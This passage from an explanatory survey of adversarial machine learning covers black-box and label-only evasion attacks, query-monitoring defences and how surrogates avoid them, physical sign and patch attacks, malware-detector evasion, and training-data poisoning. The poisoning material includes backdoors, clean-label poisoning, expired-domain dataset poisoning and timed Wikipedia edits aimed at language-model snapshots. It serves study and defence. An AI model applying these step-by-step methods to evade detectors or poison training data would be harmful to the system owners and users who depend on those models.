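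When a system reveals only its top class and that class's probability, the attacker learns nothing about the target class until it ranks first. The attack therefore starts from a photograph of the target class and gradually blends in the original image, keeping the target class ranked first. If the probability is hidden too, the attacker makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and uses the share still labeled as the target class in place of the probability.

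The image service Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack would cost about $22 if the service returned all the class probabilities and $6,500 if it returned only labels. Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, which returned scores for only a few top classes. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that one of their adversarial examples took about 20,000 queries.

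An attacker can also skip the gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes the colour of a randomly placed square by the full perturbation budget and keeps the change if it reduces the correct class's lead. The squares shrink as the search goes on. On ImageNet networks, this took between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier attack of its kind. The method never uses gradients, so gradient masking doesn't affect it. This makes it a useful check on defences that seem to resist PGD. Nguyen's evolutionary search for fooling images also used only the network's scores.

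### Following the boundary with labels alone

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced a search that uses only the model's final label:

1. Start with an image that the model already labels differently from the original. Random static will usually do. If the attacker wants a particular wrong label, the search starts from a photograph of that class.
2. Take a small random step that keeps the distance to the original the same.
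3. If the label is still wrong, move slightly closer to the original.
4. Keep the new image if its label is still wrong. Otherwise, go back and try another direction.

The search adjusts its step size. Close to a nearly flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should stay on the wrong side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long, so the search shortens them.

The search can start from static, a meaningless input far from the training data, and end at an image very close to a natural photograph. If the system rejected static, the attacker could start from a photograph of something else, although some of the blends along the way might still be unlike the training data.

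The search took about 1.2 million queries per image to converge on ResNet-50. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 16,000 passes through the network and as many gradient calculations. Brendel's final changes were still smaller, with a median squared change per pixel value of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. An attacker who wants only a convincing image can stop much earlier. In one example, the model still classified the image as a Dalmatian after about 10,000 queries, when people could clearly see it was a cat.

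Defensive distillation barely hindered the method, which does not depend on gradients. Two Clarifai models, for recognising brands and celebrities, were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks, and some of the altered images had slightly visible noise.

Brendel and colleagues' attack starts with a large change and shrinks it, much as Lowd and Meek's second algorithm had begun with an accepted message and worked back towards the spam. Despite that precedent, Brendel and colleagues describe their approach as the reverse of nearly all earlier attacks. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) later made the boundary search more efficient. It used the labels of points around the boundary to estimate which way the boundary faces, and needed significantly fewer queries than several earlier label-only attacks.

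These methods can automate the search for many kinds of failure, because they only need a way to check whether an attempt has succeeded. For a speech recogniser, the check could be whether the transcript contains enough wrong words.

### Training a surrogate

The attacks described so far use all their queries on one input and have to start again for the next. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, instead used their queries to train a surrogate model. Their target, a digit classifier that the online service MetaMind had trained on MNIST, returned only labels.

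The researchers wrote 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, had the service label them, and trained their own network, the surrogate, on the labeled images. For each digit, they then calculated which small change would most affect the surrogate's score for its label, made a new image with that change, and had the service label it. This concentrated the queries in directions where the surrogate's output varied, so that it would learn the service's decision boundaries. Each round doubled the number of images, giving 6,400 after six rounds.

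The surrogate classified only 67% of the MNIST test digits correctly, compared with about 95% for the target. But at ε = 0.3, 78.7% of the adversarial examples made for the surrogate also fooled the target. That figure rose to 84.2% when the researchers started with 150 MNIST test digits instead of their own handwriting. With simple logistic-regression surrogates, they fooled models hosted by Amazon 96.2% of the time and models hosted by Google 88.9% of the time.

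They also tried querying the target with random noise, but the surrogates failed to learn from the answers. They suggest this was because noise doesn't represent the input distribution. The labels a target gives to noise may reveal little about the boundary between a 3 and an 8.

Surrogate attacks need few queries but can be unreliable, especially when the attacker wants a specific wrong label. Chen and colleagues compared ZOO with surrogate attacks on MNIST. The best surrogate attack produced a wrong label 40.6% of the time and the attacker's chosen label 26.7% of the time, compared with 100% and 98.9% for ZOO. They considered surrogates impractical for a network as large as Inception v3.

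The choice of surrogate also affects how often attacks transfer. Papernot and colleagues tried nine network designs and found transfer rates between 43% and 76%. They called the effect limited, though it could decide whether most attacks succeed. Removing all the convolutional layers, which detect the same local patterns across an image, lowered the rate most. But a surrogate can be a different type of model from its target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that neural networks and logistic regression could each stand in for every type of model tested except decision trees.

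### Why errors transfer

The experiments by Szegedy and colleagues on separate halves of MNIST show how much transfer depends on the strength of the attack. With the smallest changes that fooled the original network, between 5% and 8% of attacked digits also fooled a network trained on the other half. Random noise of similar strength caused errors of 2% to 3%. The researchers then enlarged the changes from a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.1:

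| Attack made for | Network A, first half | Network B, first half, larger | Network C, second half, same design as A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Network B | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Network C | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

As with a shifted threshold, a change that barely crosses one network's boundary can easily fall short of another's.

Networks A and B had different designs but the same training images, while C had A's design but none of its training images. Attacks on A transferred to B more than twice as often as to C, so sharing data seems to matter more than sharing a design. But C's 43% error rate is still far above the error from noise, and A and C can share only patterns that occur in both halves of the data. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive because it comes from only three small networks.

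In another comparison, on the full training set, attacks on a network with two layers of 200 units also fooled a network with two layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time, while somewhat stronger random noise never fooled it. The same attacks fooled a classifier built on an autoencoder 2.7% of the time, so not all models share the same weaknesses.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested how often other models chose the same wrong class as a deep maxout network on attacked digits. Across all the digits that the maxout network got wrong, a linear softmax model chose the same wrong class 54.6% of the time and an RBF network did so 16.0% of the time. Agreement was higher when they counted only the digits that both models in a comparison got wrong, at 84.6% for the softmax model and 54.3% for the RBF network.

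Picking at random among nine wrong digits would give 11% agreement. The fair baseline is probably higher, because errors tend to concentrate in a few classes. In Papernot's attack on MetaMind, for instance, the model mostly classified strongly altered digits as 4s and 8s.

Goodfellow and colleagues propose that networks trained in the usual way all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. Different samples from one distribution produce similar weights, so the direction of an attack on one model is also useful against the others. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain every transferred error. Their proposal is compatible with the non-robust features account.

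By contrast, weights that stay at their random starting values would differ between networks, so attacks that rely on them should transfer poorly. Nie's heavily altered photographs, which lay far from the training data, transferred poorly. Transfer therefore seems to depend more on patterns the models learned from the training distribution than on the arbitrary labels they give to regions without training data.

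### What a black-box attacker already knows

Even a black-box attacker knows something about the task and its inputs, as Biggio and Roli point out and the query experiments confirm. Papernot and colleagues knew that MetaMind's model classified grey images of handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels in size, so they could write their own examples and choose a type of network suited to images. Lowd and Meek's spammer cut the number of queries about tenfold by testing common words instead of a whole dictionary.

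Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, give the example of a website that distinguishes people from bots by their mouse movements and clicks. An attacker can guess that click time matters, look up typical human reaction times, and probe that range. The attacker can use general knowledge about people to estimate where the legitimate data lie before making any queries.

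### Limiting and watching the queries

The simplest defence is to return less information. In Ilyas's tests, hiding the probabilities raised the median number of queries more than 200-fold. The error the attack exploits remains, however, and more efficient label-only methods reduce the number of extra queries.

A system can also make its scores unreliable. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) calls gradient estimation and random search the two common approaches to score-based attacks, so the basic methods have changed little since 2019. Both depend on small differences between the scores of nearly identical inputs. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) uses noise to obscure these differences. If each score has an independent random error of 0.01 and the true difference is 0.001, the attacker has to repeat both queries about 200 times just to reduce the error to the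 size of the difference. An attacker who expects the noise can average repeated queries in this way, or make larger test changes so that the score differences are easier to detect.

Multiplying all the logits by one random positive number obscures the scores without changing the label. With logits of 3, 1 and 0, the top class has a probability of 84%. Halving the logits lowers this to 63%, and doubling them raises it to 98%. These changes mask small differences in the scores. But an attacker who sees all three probabilities can, in principle, cancel out the factor, because the logarithm of the ratio between the first and second probabilities is two-thirds of the logarithm of the ratio between the first and third, whatever the factor. Label-only attacks are unaffected because they don't use the scores.

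A defender can also watch for sequences of similar queries. Ordinary users rarely submit thousands of nearly identical photographs, but an attacker estimating gradients or searching for a boundary does. A monitor could store a compact record of each input and block accounts that send too many close variants.

Surrogate training is harder to catch this way. Papernot's 6,400 queries came from 100 images of digits, or 64 per image, while Ilyas's easiest setting took a median of 11,550 queries around a single image. Papernot and colleagues also proposed making new variants of only a random selection of images in later rounds, which stops the number of queries from doubling each time. Once the surrogate is ready, the attacker can prepare each new adversarial example offline and submit it once, so there is no sequence of queries to detect.

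Sethi and Kantardzic provide some indirect evidence about attackers who expect to be watched. They simulated attackers who don't need any particular input to succeed and can therefore look for blind spots anywhere in the input space. A blacklist of earlier attacks was ineffective against attackers who reverse-engineered the classifier and then produced highly varied inputs. The blacklist was meant to stop finished attacks, not the probing before them, but a monitor that looks for similar queries would have the same problem if the probes were as varied.

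Lowd and Meek asked whether an attacker's knowledge would still be useful if the filter were retrained often. Szegedy's results suggest that some of it would be. When two networks had no training images in common, 22% to 50% of the enlarged attacks on one still worked on the other, so retraining on new examples of the same kind would probably leave many of the same weaknesses.

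## Do these attacks work on physical objects and real security software?

In the attacks described so far, the attacker sets the exact numbers the model receives, such as pixel values or keyword counts. In practice, an attacker often has to change an object or a file, which a camera or a program then converts into numbers. A sticker on a road sign has to work from many distances and in changing light. A malicious program must still run after the changes, and people must still be able to read a spam email.

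Changing a file's features slightly can be harder in practice than changing them a lot. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives examples from malware. Removing a single JavaScript tag may stop a malicious PDF from working, while adding many instructions that do nothing can change its features a lot and leave it just as dangerous. Some combinations of features are also impossible. For example, an attacker can't make a PDF smaller just by adding an object to it.

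### Printing and photographing a perturbation

Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and altered ImageNet photographs on an office printer. They photographed the pages with a phone in normal indoor light, cropped the pictures automatically and gave them to Inception v3. They did nothing to prepare the perturbations for printing. Each test used 102 randomly chosen images, and the table shows how many the network classified correctly at ε = 16:

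| Attack | Clean images, photographed | Altered images, digital | Altered images, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Repeated steps | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely class | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% |

The attack that worked best on digital images lost the most effectiveness when the images were printed and photographed. At ε = 4 it barely worked, with 75.8% of the altered photographs classified correctly compared with 76.8% of the clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues think its repeated steps create subtler patterns, which printing and photographing are more likely to destroy. In separate simulations, blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80–90% of the attacks that used repeated steps, while changes in brightness and contrast had much less effect.

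Attacks that fooled the network with high confidence were sometimes less likely to survive being photographed. Among images that had fooled the network with at least 80% confidence, the camera undid 60% of the ordinary repeated attacks, compared with 40% for randomly chosen images. Some of the confidence apparently came from fine pixel patterns that the camera didn't preserve.

### Optimising over many views

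An attacker can include the camera in the search. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, look for an altered version x′ of an object x that maximises

E[log P(target | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here t is a random transformation, such as a rotation combined with a change in lighting, and E is the average over all such transformations. The distance d measures how different the two versions look, and λ sets the penalty for a visible difference. The search works as follows:

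1. Draw a batch of random transformations and apply each to the current version of the object.
2. Calculate the gradient for each result and average them.
3. Take a step along the average, then draw new transformations and repeat.

Suppose one pattern raises the target's log-probability by 3 from the front but lowers it by 2 from the side, while another raises it by 1 from both. An ordinary attack on the front view would choose the first pattern. This method averages over the two views, so it chooses the second, which raises the log-probability by 1 on average, compared with 0.5 for the first.

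Athalye and colleagues altered the surface colours of solid objects. From any angle, each pixel in the picture is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so they could trace the gradient back from the picture to the surface. They also simulated camera noise and the colour errors of a 3D printer. Inception v3 labelled their printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in only 2. It labelled a printed baseball an espresso in 59 photographs and gave it another wrong label in 31.

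An attack that must work from more viewpoints generally requires a larger change. In simulation, the average distance per pixel from the original was about a hundred times larger for solid objects than for flat images. Physical attacks therefore tend to differ more from natural images than the nearly invisible digital ones.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, used a similar method to design black and white stickers that look like graffiti. To find where the classifier was most sensitive, they first let the search alter the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels. They then placed the stickers there and ran the search again, using both real photographs and simulated changes. Another penalty discouraged colours that a printer can't reproduce.

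The main target was a classifier the researchers had trained to recognise 17 US road signs. It classified a stop sign with these stickers as a 45 mph speed limit sign from all 15 positions tested, between 5 and 40 feet away. In video from a car approaching at up to 20 mph, it made the same mistake in 84.8% of the sampled frames. The margin was sometimes narrow. In one image, taken from five feet away at a 45-degree angle, the classifier gave the speed limit 37% and the stop sign 31%.

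Eykholt's team cropped the sign out of each picture by hand, whereas a car first has to find the sign in the scene. With looser, partly random crops, the classifier chose the intended wrong label about 70% of the time and some wrong label about 90%. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the stickers did not work on detectors, which locate and name objects in a whole scene. Eykholt's team then extended the method to attack YOLO, a widely used detector.

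### A patch that works in any scene

In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues dropped the requirement that the change be hard to notice. They designed a colourful sticker to work on average across many background photographs, positions, sizes and angles, so an attacker doesn't need to know what else will be in the picture. The network VGG16 was 97% confident that a photograph of a banana on a table showed a banana. After they put the printed sticker on the table, the network was 99% confident that the photograph showed a toaster.

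A picture of a real toaster, pasted into photographs at the same size, was much less effective than the patch. Brown and colleagues suggest that a classifier that must give one label to a whole scene learns to pick out the most prominent object, and that the patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. If so, the patch combines two of the weaknesses described earlier, because it exploits what the network learned about toasters from ordinary photographs but exaggerates it beyond anything such photographs contain.

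The patch transferred only weakly to another developer's phone app, where it had to fill a large part of the picture to work. The researchers had not optimised its colours for printing, which may explain part of the difference.

### Tests on commercial cars

The largest test on commercial cars gave much weaker results than the laboratory studies. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide signs from four recent car models sold in the US. Two of the models could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed-limit signs. The researchers tried three published sticker attacks, including Eykholt's, and designed each on two surrogate detectors, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector.

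Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations failed in all three runs. The other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, succeeded every time. The success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested transfer to other models. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks because the original code was not public. They drove at 5 mph in sunshine, so results might differ in other conditions.

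Attacks may fail partly because many cars store the signs they detect. Wang and colleagues showed each of four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still registered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If the car has ten independent chances to detect the sign and the attack succeeds 90% of the time at each, the sign stays hidden throughout only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the time. Making the car detect a sign that isn't there is easier, because one success is enough. With a 10% chance at each of ten moments, the attack has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

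Memory can't explain all the failed attacks, though. All six attacks on the one car without a memory for signs failed, and the car that the attacks fooled had one. The surrogate models may have been too different from the detectors in most of the cars.

In the two successful combinations, the car never displayed the stop sign, which means its whole sign-recognition function failed. The tests did not measure whether a car would drive through the junction, and a driver could still see the sign and stop.

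Attacks on online image services also seem to work less well than published results suggest. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that recent studies report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but it found the attacks less effective against actual cloud services. It attributes the difference to several common mistakes in how researchers test attacks.

### The spam arms race

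Spammers were evading real filters long before these experiments. Biggio and Roli describe how spammers misspelled words that filters associated with spam and added words common in legitimate emails. The filter may never have seen a misspelled word before, while the added words make the email more like the legitimate messages in its training data.

In 2005, spammers moved their text into attached images. Defenders began to store signatures of known spam images and used text recognition to read new ones. Spammers then added random noise that confused the text recognition but left the message readable to people, which made the images look like CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to keep out spam bots. In response, defenders trained classifiers on basic visual features of the images. Image spam has since declined, but spammers have continued to find other tricks.

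No step in this contest required a gradient. Unusual inputs also carry a risk for the attacker. Few legitimate emails contain pictures that look like CAPTCHAs, so the noise used to disguise spam can make the spam easier to detect.

### Malware that still has to work

Tong and colleagues tested PDF malware detectors with EvadeML, an attack that produces working malicious files. EvadeML randomly inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious PDF, then opens each new version in a sandbox (an isolated system) to check whether it still behaves maliciously. It keeps the working versions that the detector scores as least suspicious and changes them further.

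Adversarial training is quicker if the simulated attacks alter the feature values directly, because no one has to build and test real files, but such attacks may be impossible to carry out. Tong and colleagues therefore identified conserved features, which an attacker can't change on their own without breaking the malware. One example is the entry that runs JavaScript when the document opens. They then retrained the detectors on simulated attacks that left these features alone. The table shows how many of 100 malicious files EvadeML failed to get past each detector:

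| Detector | Original | Retrained on any feature changes | Retrained with conserved features fixed | Retrained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (document structure) | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost (document structure) | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate (content, numerical features) | 2% | 100% | not applicable | 96% |
| PDFRate (content, yes-or-no features) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

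Retraining on EvadeML mostly prepared the detectors for that one attack, although it looks like the best option for SL2013. MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add, evaded most of the detectors retrained on EvadeML every time. It never evaded those retrained with conserved features held fixed.

Only 8 of SL2013's 6,087 features were conserved, and a standard statistical method for choosing the eight most useful features found just three of them. Training data show which features have accompanied malware, but not which ones an attacker could easily change. For example, a missing author name may be a good clue only because attackers haven't bothered to add one. An attacker who does add one makes the file look more like ordinary documents, so the attack doesn't need to move into a region the training data don't cover.

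Conserved features alone are not enough for a reliable detector. A version of SL2013 that used only its eight conserved features resisted EvadeML completely but made too many errors on ordinary files. Tong and colleagues also wrote important PDF tags in a numerical code, which is valid in PDFs but which one implementation of PDFRate failed to decode. This always defeated a detector that used only conserved features. The detector that used all the features, and had been retrained with the conserved ones fixed, caught 98% of the files.

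### Thirteen bytes and Gmail

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes a gradient-based attack on Gmail's malware scanning, carried out with Google's permission. Gmail used a model called Magika to identify each attachment's file type and send it to a suitable scanner. An attacker who fools Magika can get a malicious PDF sent to a scanner meant for another file type. The attack was white-box because Magika's public parameters were the same as those used in Gmail.

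Magika reads only 1,536 bytes, taken from the beginning, middle and end of a file. The attack uses the gradient to find the most influential bytes, tries new values for them and keeps the best change. When Nasr and colleagues didn't require the files to keep working, changing five bytes fooled Magika about 90% of the time. When they changed only places such as comments and file names, where edits don't affect what the file does, 13 bytes were enough for 90% success across seven common file types. They use "blind spots" to mean these editable places, not gaps in training data.

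The researchers also got a malicious PDF through the entire Gmail pipeline to a second account they owned. They chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed, removed its .pdf extension and altered it to evade older file-type checks as well. When the file kept its extension, Gmail appeared to send it straight to the PDF scanner. The test shows that the whole system could fail under these conditions, but the 90% figure applies only to Magika.

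Retraining Magika from a different random starting point reduced the success rate of a ten-byte attack from 90% to 35%, but attackers could regain much of that success by training several surrogate models. The researchers developed a stronger defence, which Gmail now uses. Even a well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes succeeds against it only 20% of the time.

### What do real attackers do?

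In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence of an attack that used gradients. They also examined phishing websites that a security company's deep-learning detector had struggled with. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training set. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found simple tricks that had been known for decades.

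This is some of the most direct evidence on whether real attacks leave the training distribution. Most attacks in this sample did, but apparently without the attackers searching for weak regions. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted. However, the sample contains only pages near the decision boundary, so it would miss any page that the detector confidently classified as harmless, which is what a maximum-confidence attack tries to produce.

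Real systems also make gradients and queries less useful to attackers. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the first ones are meant to stop large-scale activity such as repeated queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer may not know which action caused a block. In a 2021 phishing contest, the teams that came first and third relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winners used 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first, so query counts alone don't measure how much time an attacker needs.

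The argument that attackers have easier options is not new. Tong and colleagues note that Gilmer and others had already questioned the usual assumptions about attackers' goals and abilities. Nasr and colleagues point out that someone who wants to fool an image classifier can often just try random examples or change the brightness until something works.

Documented cases mostly support this view. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks and found that many were demonstrations by researchers with no malicious intent. The evasion cases it lists include tax theft from a government and attacks on spam filters. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) interviewed practitioners and found evidence of semi-automated fraud against machine-learning systems, but none of the evidence in either paper establishes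 that criminals used gradients.

The evidence had changed little by May 2026, when *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) again cited the lack of any confirmed case in network intrusion. The paper argues that outsiders can't see a deployed detector's gradients and that simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical. In the Gmail experiment, however, the gradients were available because the model was public. Attackers also had a reason to use them, since fooling Magika was easier than disguising malware from a specialised scanner.

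Even if criminals used such an attack, investigators might not recognise it. Thirteen unusual bytes in a file's comments could come from a gradient calculation or from trial and error. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore call for forensic research on adversarial examples and acknowledge that real attackers may be computing gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

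## How does poisoned training data create errors that testing does not reveal?

The attacks described so far look for inputs that a trained model already gets wrong. An attacker who can add or alter training examples can instead choose in advance which inputs the model will get wrong. If the developers' test data contain none of these inputs, the model can pass every accuracy test and still fail on the ones the attacker chose.

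### What a poisoner may want

Some poisoning attacks lower a model's overall accuracy. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker could put words common in legitimate email into spam, so that a filter trained on the spam would start to block legitimate messages. Biggio and Roli compare such attacks to denial of service. These attacks do a lot of damage, but developers with a clean, correctly labelled test set should notice it.

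A targeted attack is harder to notice because it changes the model's answer for one chosen input, such as a particular person's photograph, and leaves its other answers unchanged. A test set drawn at random will almost never contain that photograph.

A backdoor can cause errors on many inputs, but only those that contain a trigger the attacker has chosen, such as a sticker or an odd phrase. If the trigger occurs naturally in one input in a million, a test set of 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of containing it, and a single error would lower the measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

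### Choosing the poison

An evasion attacker can judge a candidate input by running the model on it. A poisoning attacker has to work out what model the developers would end up with after training on the candidate. Biggio and Roli write this as one optimisation problem inside another:

choose D′ to maximise L(D_val, w*)

where w* is the w that minimises the training loss on D_train and D′ together

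D′ is the set of poisoned examples, and D_val is a set of clean examples the attacker uses to measure the damage. The inner problem is ordinary training. An attacker who wants specific mistakes relabels D_val with the desired wrong answers and minimises, rather than maximises, the loss on it.

Suppose a malware detector gives each file a suspicion score and puts its threshold halfway between the average scores of the two classes. Nine legitimate files have scores from −4 to 4, with an average of 0, and the malicious files average 10, so the threshold is 5. The attacker adds one file with score x, labelled legitimate. The legitimate average becomes x/10, and the threshold becomes

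(x/10 + 10)/2 = 5 + x/20

The attacker can raise the threshold to 7 by adding one file with a score of 40, far above anything else in the data. Adding six files with a score of 10, which is ordinary for malware, would have the same effect. So the attacker can replace a few extreme examples with a larger number of moderate ones.

In most models the effect of a poisoned example has no such simple formula. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, found a way to calculate it for a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier whose boundary depends only on the training examples closest to it or on the wrong side. Their attack works as follows:

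1. Copy an example from the class under attack, such as a handwritten 7, and label it as the other class, 1.
2. Train the SVM with this example included, and measure its loss on the validation set.
3. Calculate how the loss would change if the poisoned example moved slightly in each direction.
4. Move the example a small, fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss most, update the SVM, and repeat until the loss stops rising.

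Step 3 is the difficult one because moving the example also moves the boundary. In a trained SVM, certain training examples lie exactly on the edge of the margin around the boundary. The researchers required those examples to stay on the edge after a tiny move, which gave them a set of linear equations for the change in the boundary, so they did not need to retrain from scratch for every direction.

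The experiments used three pairs of MNIST digits, with 100 training images for each pair. In the runs shown, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The effect of the wrong label alone, visible at the first step of each run, was much smaller. But one image is 1% of such a small training set, and the results varied a lot between runs.

The same approach is impractical for deep networks, where the equations take too much computation to solve and are numerically unstable. Biggio and Roli describe a later method that runs the training procedure backwards to get the gradient.

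### A trigger that clean data never contain

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network and accepts the result if it does well on a private test set. Their first example was an MNIST classifier with an accuracy of 99.5%. They checked that the bottom right corner was dark in every clean image, then used either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels there as the trigger.

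To plant the backdoor, the researchers picked training images at random, added copies with the trigger, and gave each copy the attacker's chosen label. They then trained the network as usual, though they sometimes had to adjust settings such as the step size. With the single-pixel trigger, they tested all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. The error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the original network's, and sometimes slightly lower. When the trigger was present, the network gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time.

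In another version, the trigger made the network add one to every digit, so that a 3 became a 4:

| Network | Error on clean images | Failure to give the attacker's label when triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50% | not applicable |
| Backdoored | 0.48% | 0.56% |

A customer who compared only the clean error rates would choose the backdoored network.

Images with the trigger lie outside the clean training distribution, so the test set doesn't include them. Unlike the blind spots described earlier, where the model has no data and its answer depends on how it happens to extrapolate, this region contains data supplied by the attacker, and the model has learned the wrong answer as thoroughly as it learned everything else. Some of the network's first-layer filters responded specifically to the trigger. A triggered image is outside the distribution the customer has in mind but inside the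 one the network was trained on, so a check for unfamiliar inputs could miss it if the developers set up the check with the poisoned data.

Gu and colleagues also attacked a detector for US traffic signs, using triggers about the size of a Post-it note. With a yellow square as the trigger, the detector mistook 90.3% of the marked stop signs for speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean images fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. When they stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The attacker could choose almost any mark as the trigger, whereas the stop-sign stickers described earlier had to exploit weaknesses already in the classifier.

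Checking each class separately might have raised the customer's suspicion in this case, though it would not have revealed the cause. With a picture of a bomb as the trigger, average accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 points, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%.

Retraining doesn't necessarily remove a backdoor. Many developers download a network and retrain only its last layers for their own task. When Gu and colleagues did this with Swedish signs, the backdoored network was 74.9% accurate on clean signs, slightly better than a network without the backdoor. On signs with the trigger, it was 61.6% accurate, compared with 70.2% for the other network. They then amplified the neurons that responded to the trigger, which lowered the backdoored network's accuracy to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and 68.3% on clean signs. Someone who controls only the data can't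 do this, because it requires changing the network's weights directly.

### Poison with correct labels

In BadNets, anyone who looked through the training set could find an image of a 3 labelled as a 4. Clean-label poisoning avoids this by using examples whose labels look right to a person.

Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to label a particular photograph of a fish, t, as a dog. They take an ordinary photograph of a dog, b, and look for an image x that minimises

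‖z(x) − z(t)‖² + β·‖x − b‖²

where z(x) is the list of internal features that a network computes from x. The first term pulls the features of x towards those of the fish. The second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog, and β sets the balance between the two. The result still looks like a dog, and anyone asked to label it will correctly call it one.

Suppose the classifier gives each image the label of the training example with the most similar features. The nearest real fish is at a distance of 1 from t, and the nearest real dog is at a distance of 5, so the classifier correctly labels t as a fish. If the poisoned dog is at a distance of 0.2, the classifier labels t as a dog. The poison affects only images that are closer to it than to any genuine example, so test accuracy hardly changes.

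Earlier experiments suggest that both steps are realistic. In the iCub study, attackers shifted the features of a detergent bottle so that they lay among those of cups, and Ilyas's relabelling experiment showed that networks learn from perturbations people can't see. But the attacker has to know roughly what features the developers will use, so the method suits cases where the developers keep the early layers of a public network fixed. If they retrain the whole network, its features change, and those of the poisoned dog may no longer be close to those of the fish.

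This attack targets a natural photograph that may be typical of the training distribution. Unlike a backdoor, it doesn't require an unusual input when the model is in use, so rejecting unfamiliar inputs would not stop it.

### Getting poison into a training set

Most researchers who study poisoning assume that the attacker can add examples to the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an attacker could do this. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some addresses belong to domains whose owners have stopped paying for them. Anyone can buy such a domain and serve different images to everyone who later downloads the dataset.

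An attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in the dataset LAION-400M, or about 40,000, for $60. Older datasets tend to contain more expired domains, but new ones contain them too. An attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of COYO-700M's images for less than $1,000 on the day it was released, because its creators had taken nearly a year to collect it. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned, but served only error messages.

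The buyer of a domain can change the images but not the captions. To test whether this is enough, the researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-and-text model on it. They replaced images whose captions already mentioned the class they wanted the model to predict. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. A similar attack made a safety filter label a chosen image as not safe for work more than 90% of the time. Nobody checks hundreds of millions of pairs by hand, so the captions need not match the new images, and the attacker does not need the disguise that clean-label poisoning provides.

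Attackers could also poison training data through Wikipedia. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but language-model developers train on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia makes twice a month by copying articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues could predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about 30 minutes. About a third of the reversions they studied came more than an hour after the edit. They estimated that an attacker who timed edits well could get malicious text into the snapshot's copies of 6.5% of English articles, assuming Wikipedia didn't block the attacker for making so many edits. The researchers made no edits themselves.

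A search of two datasets found no signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain attack. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was using it to show advertisements.

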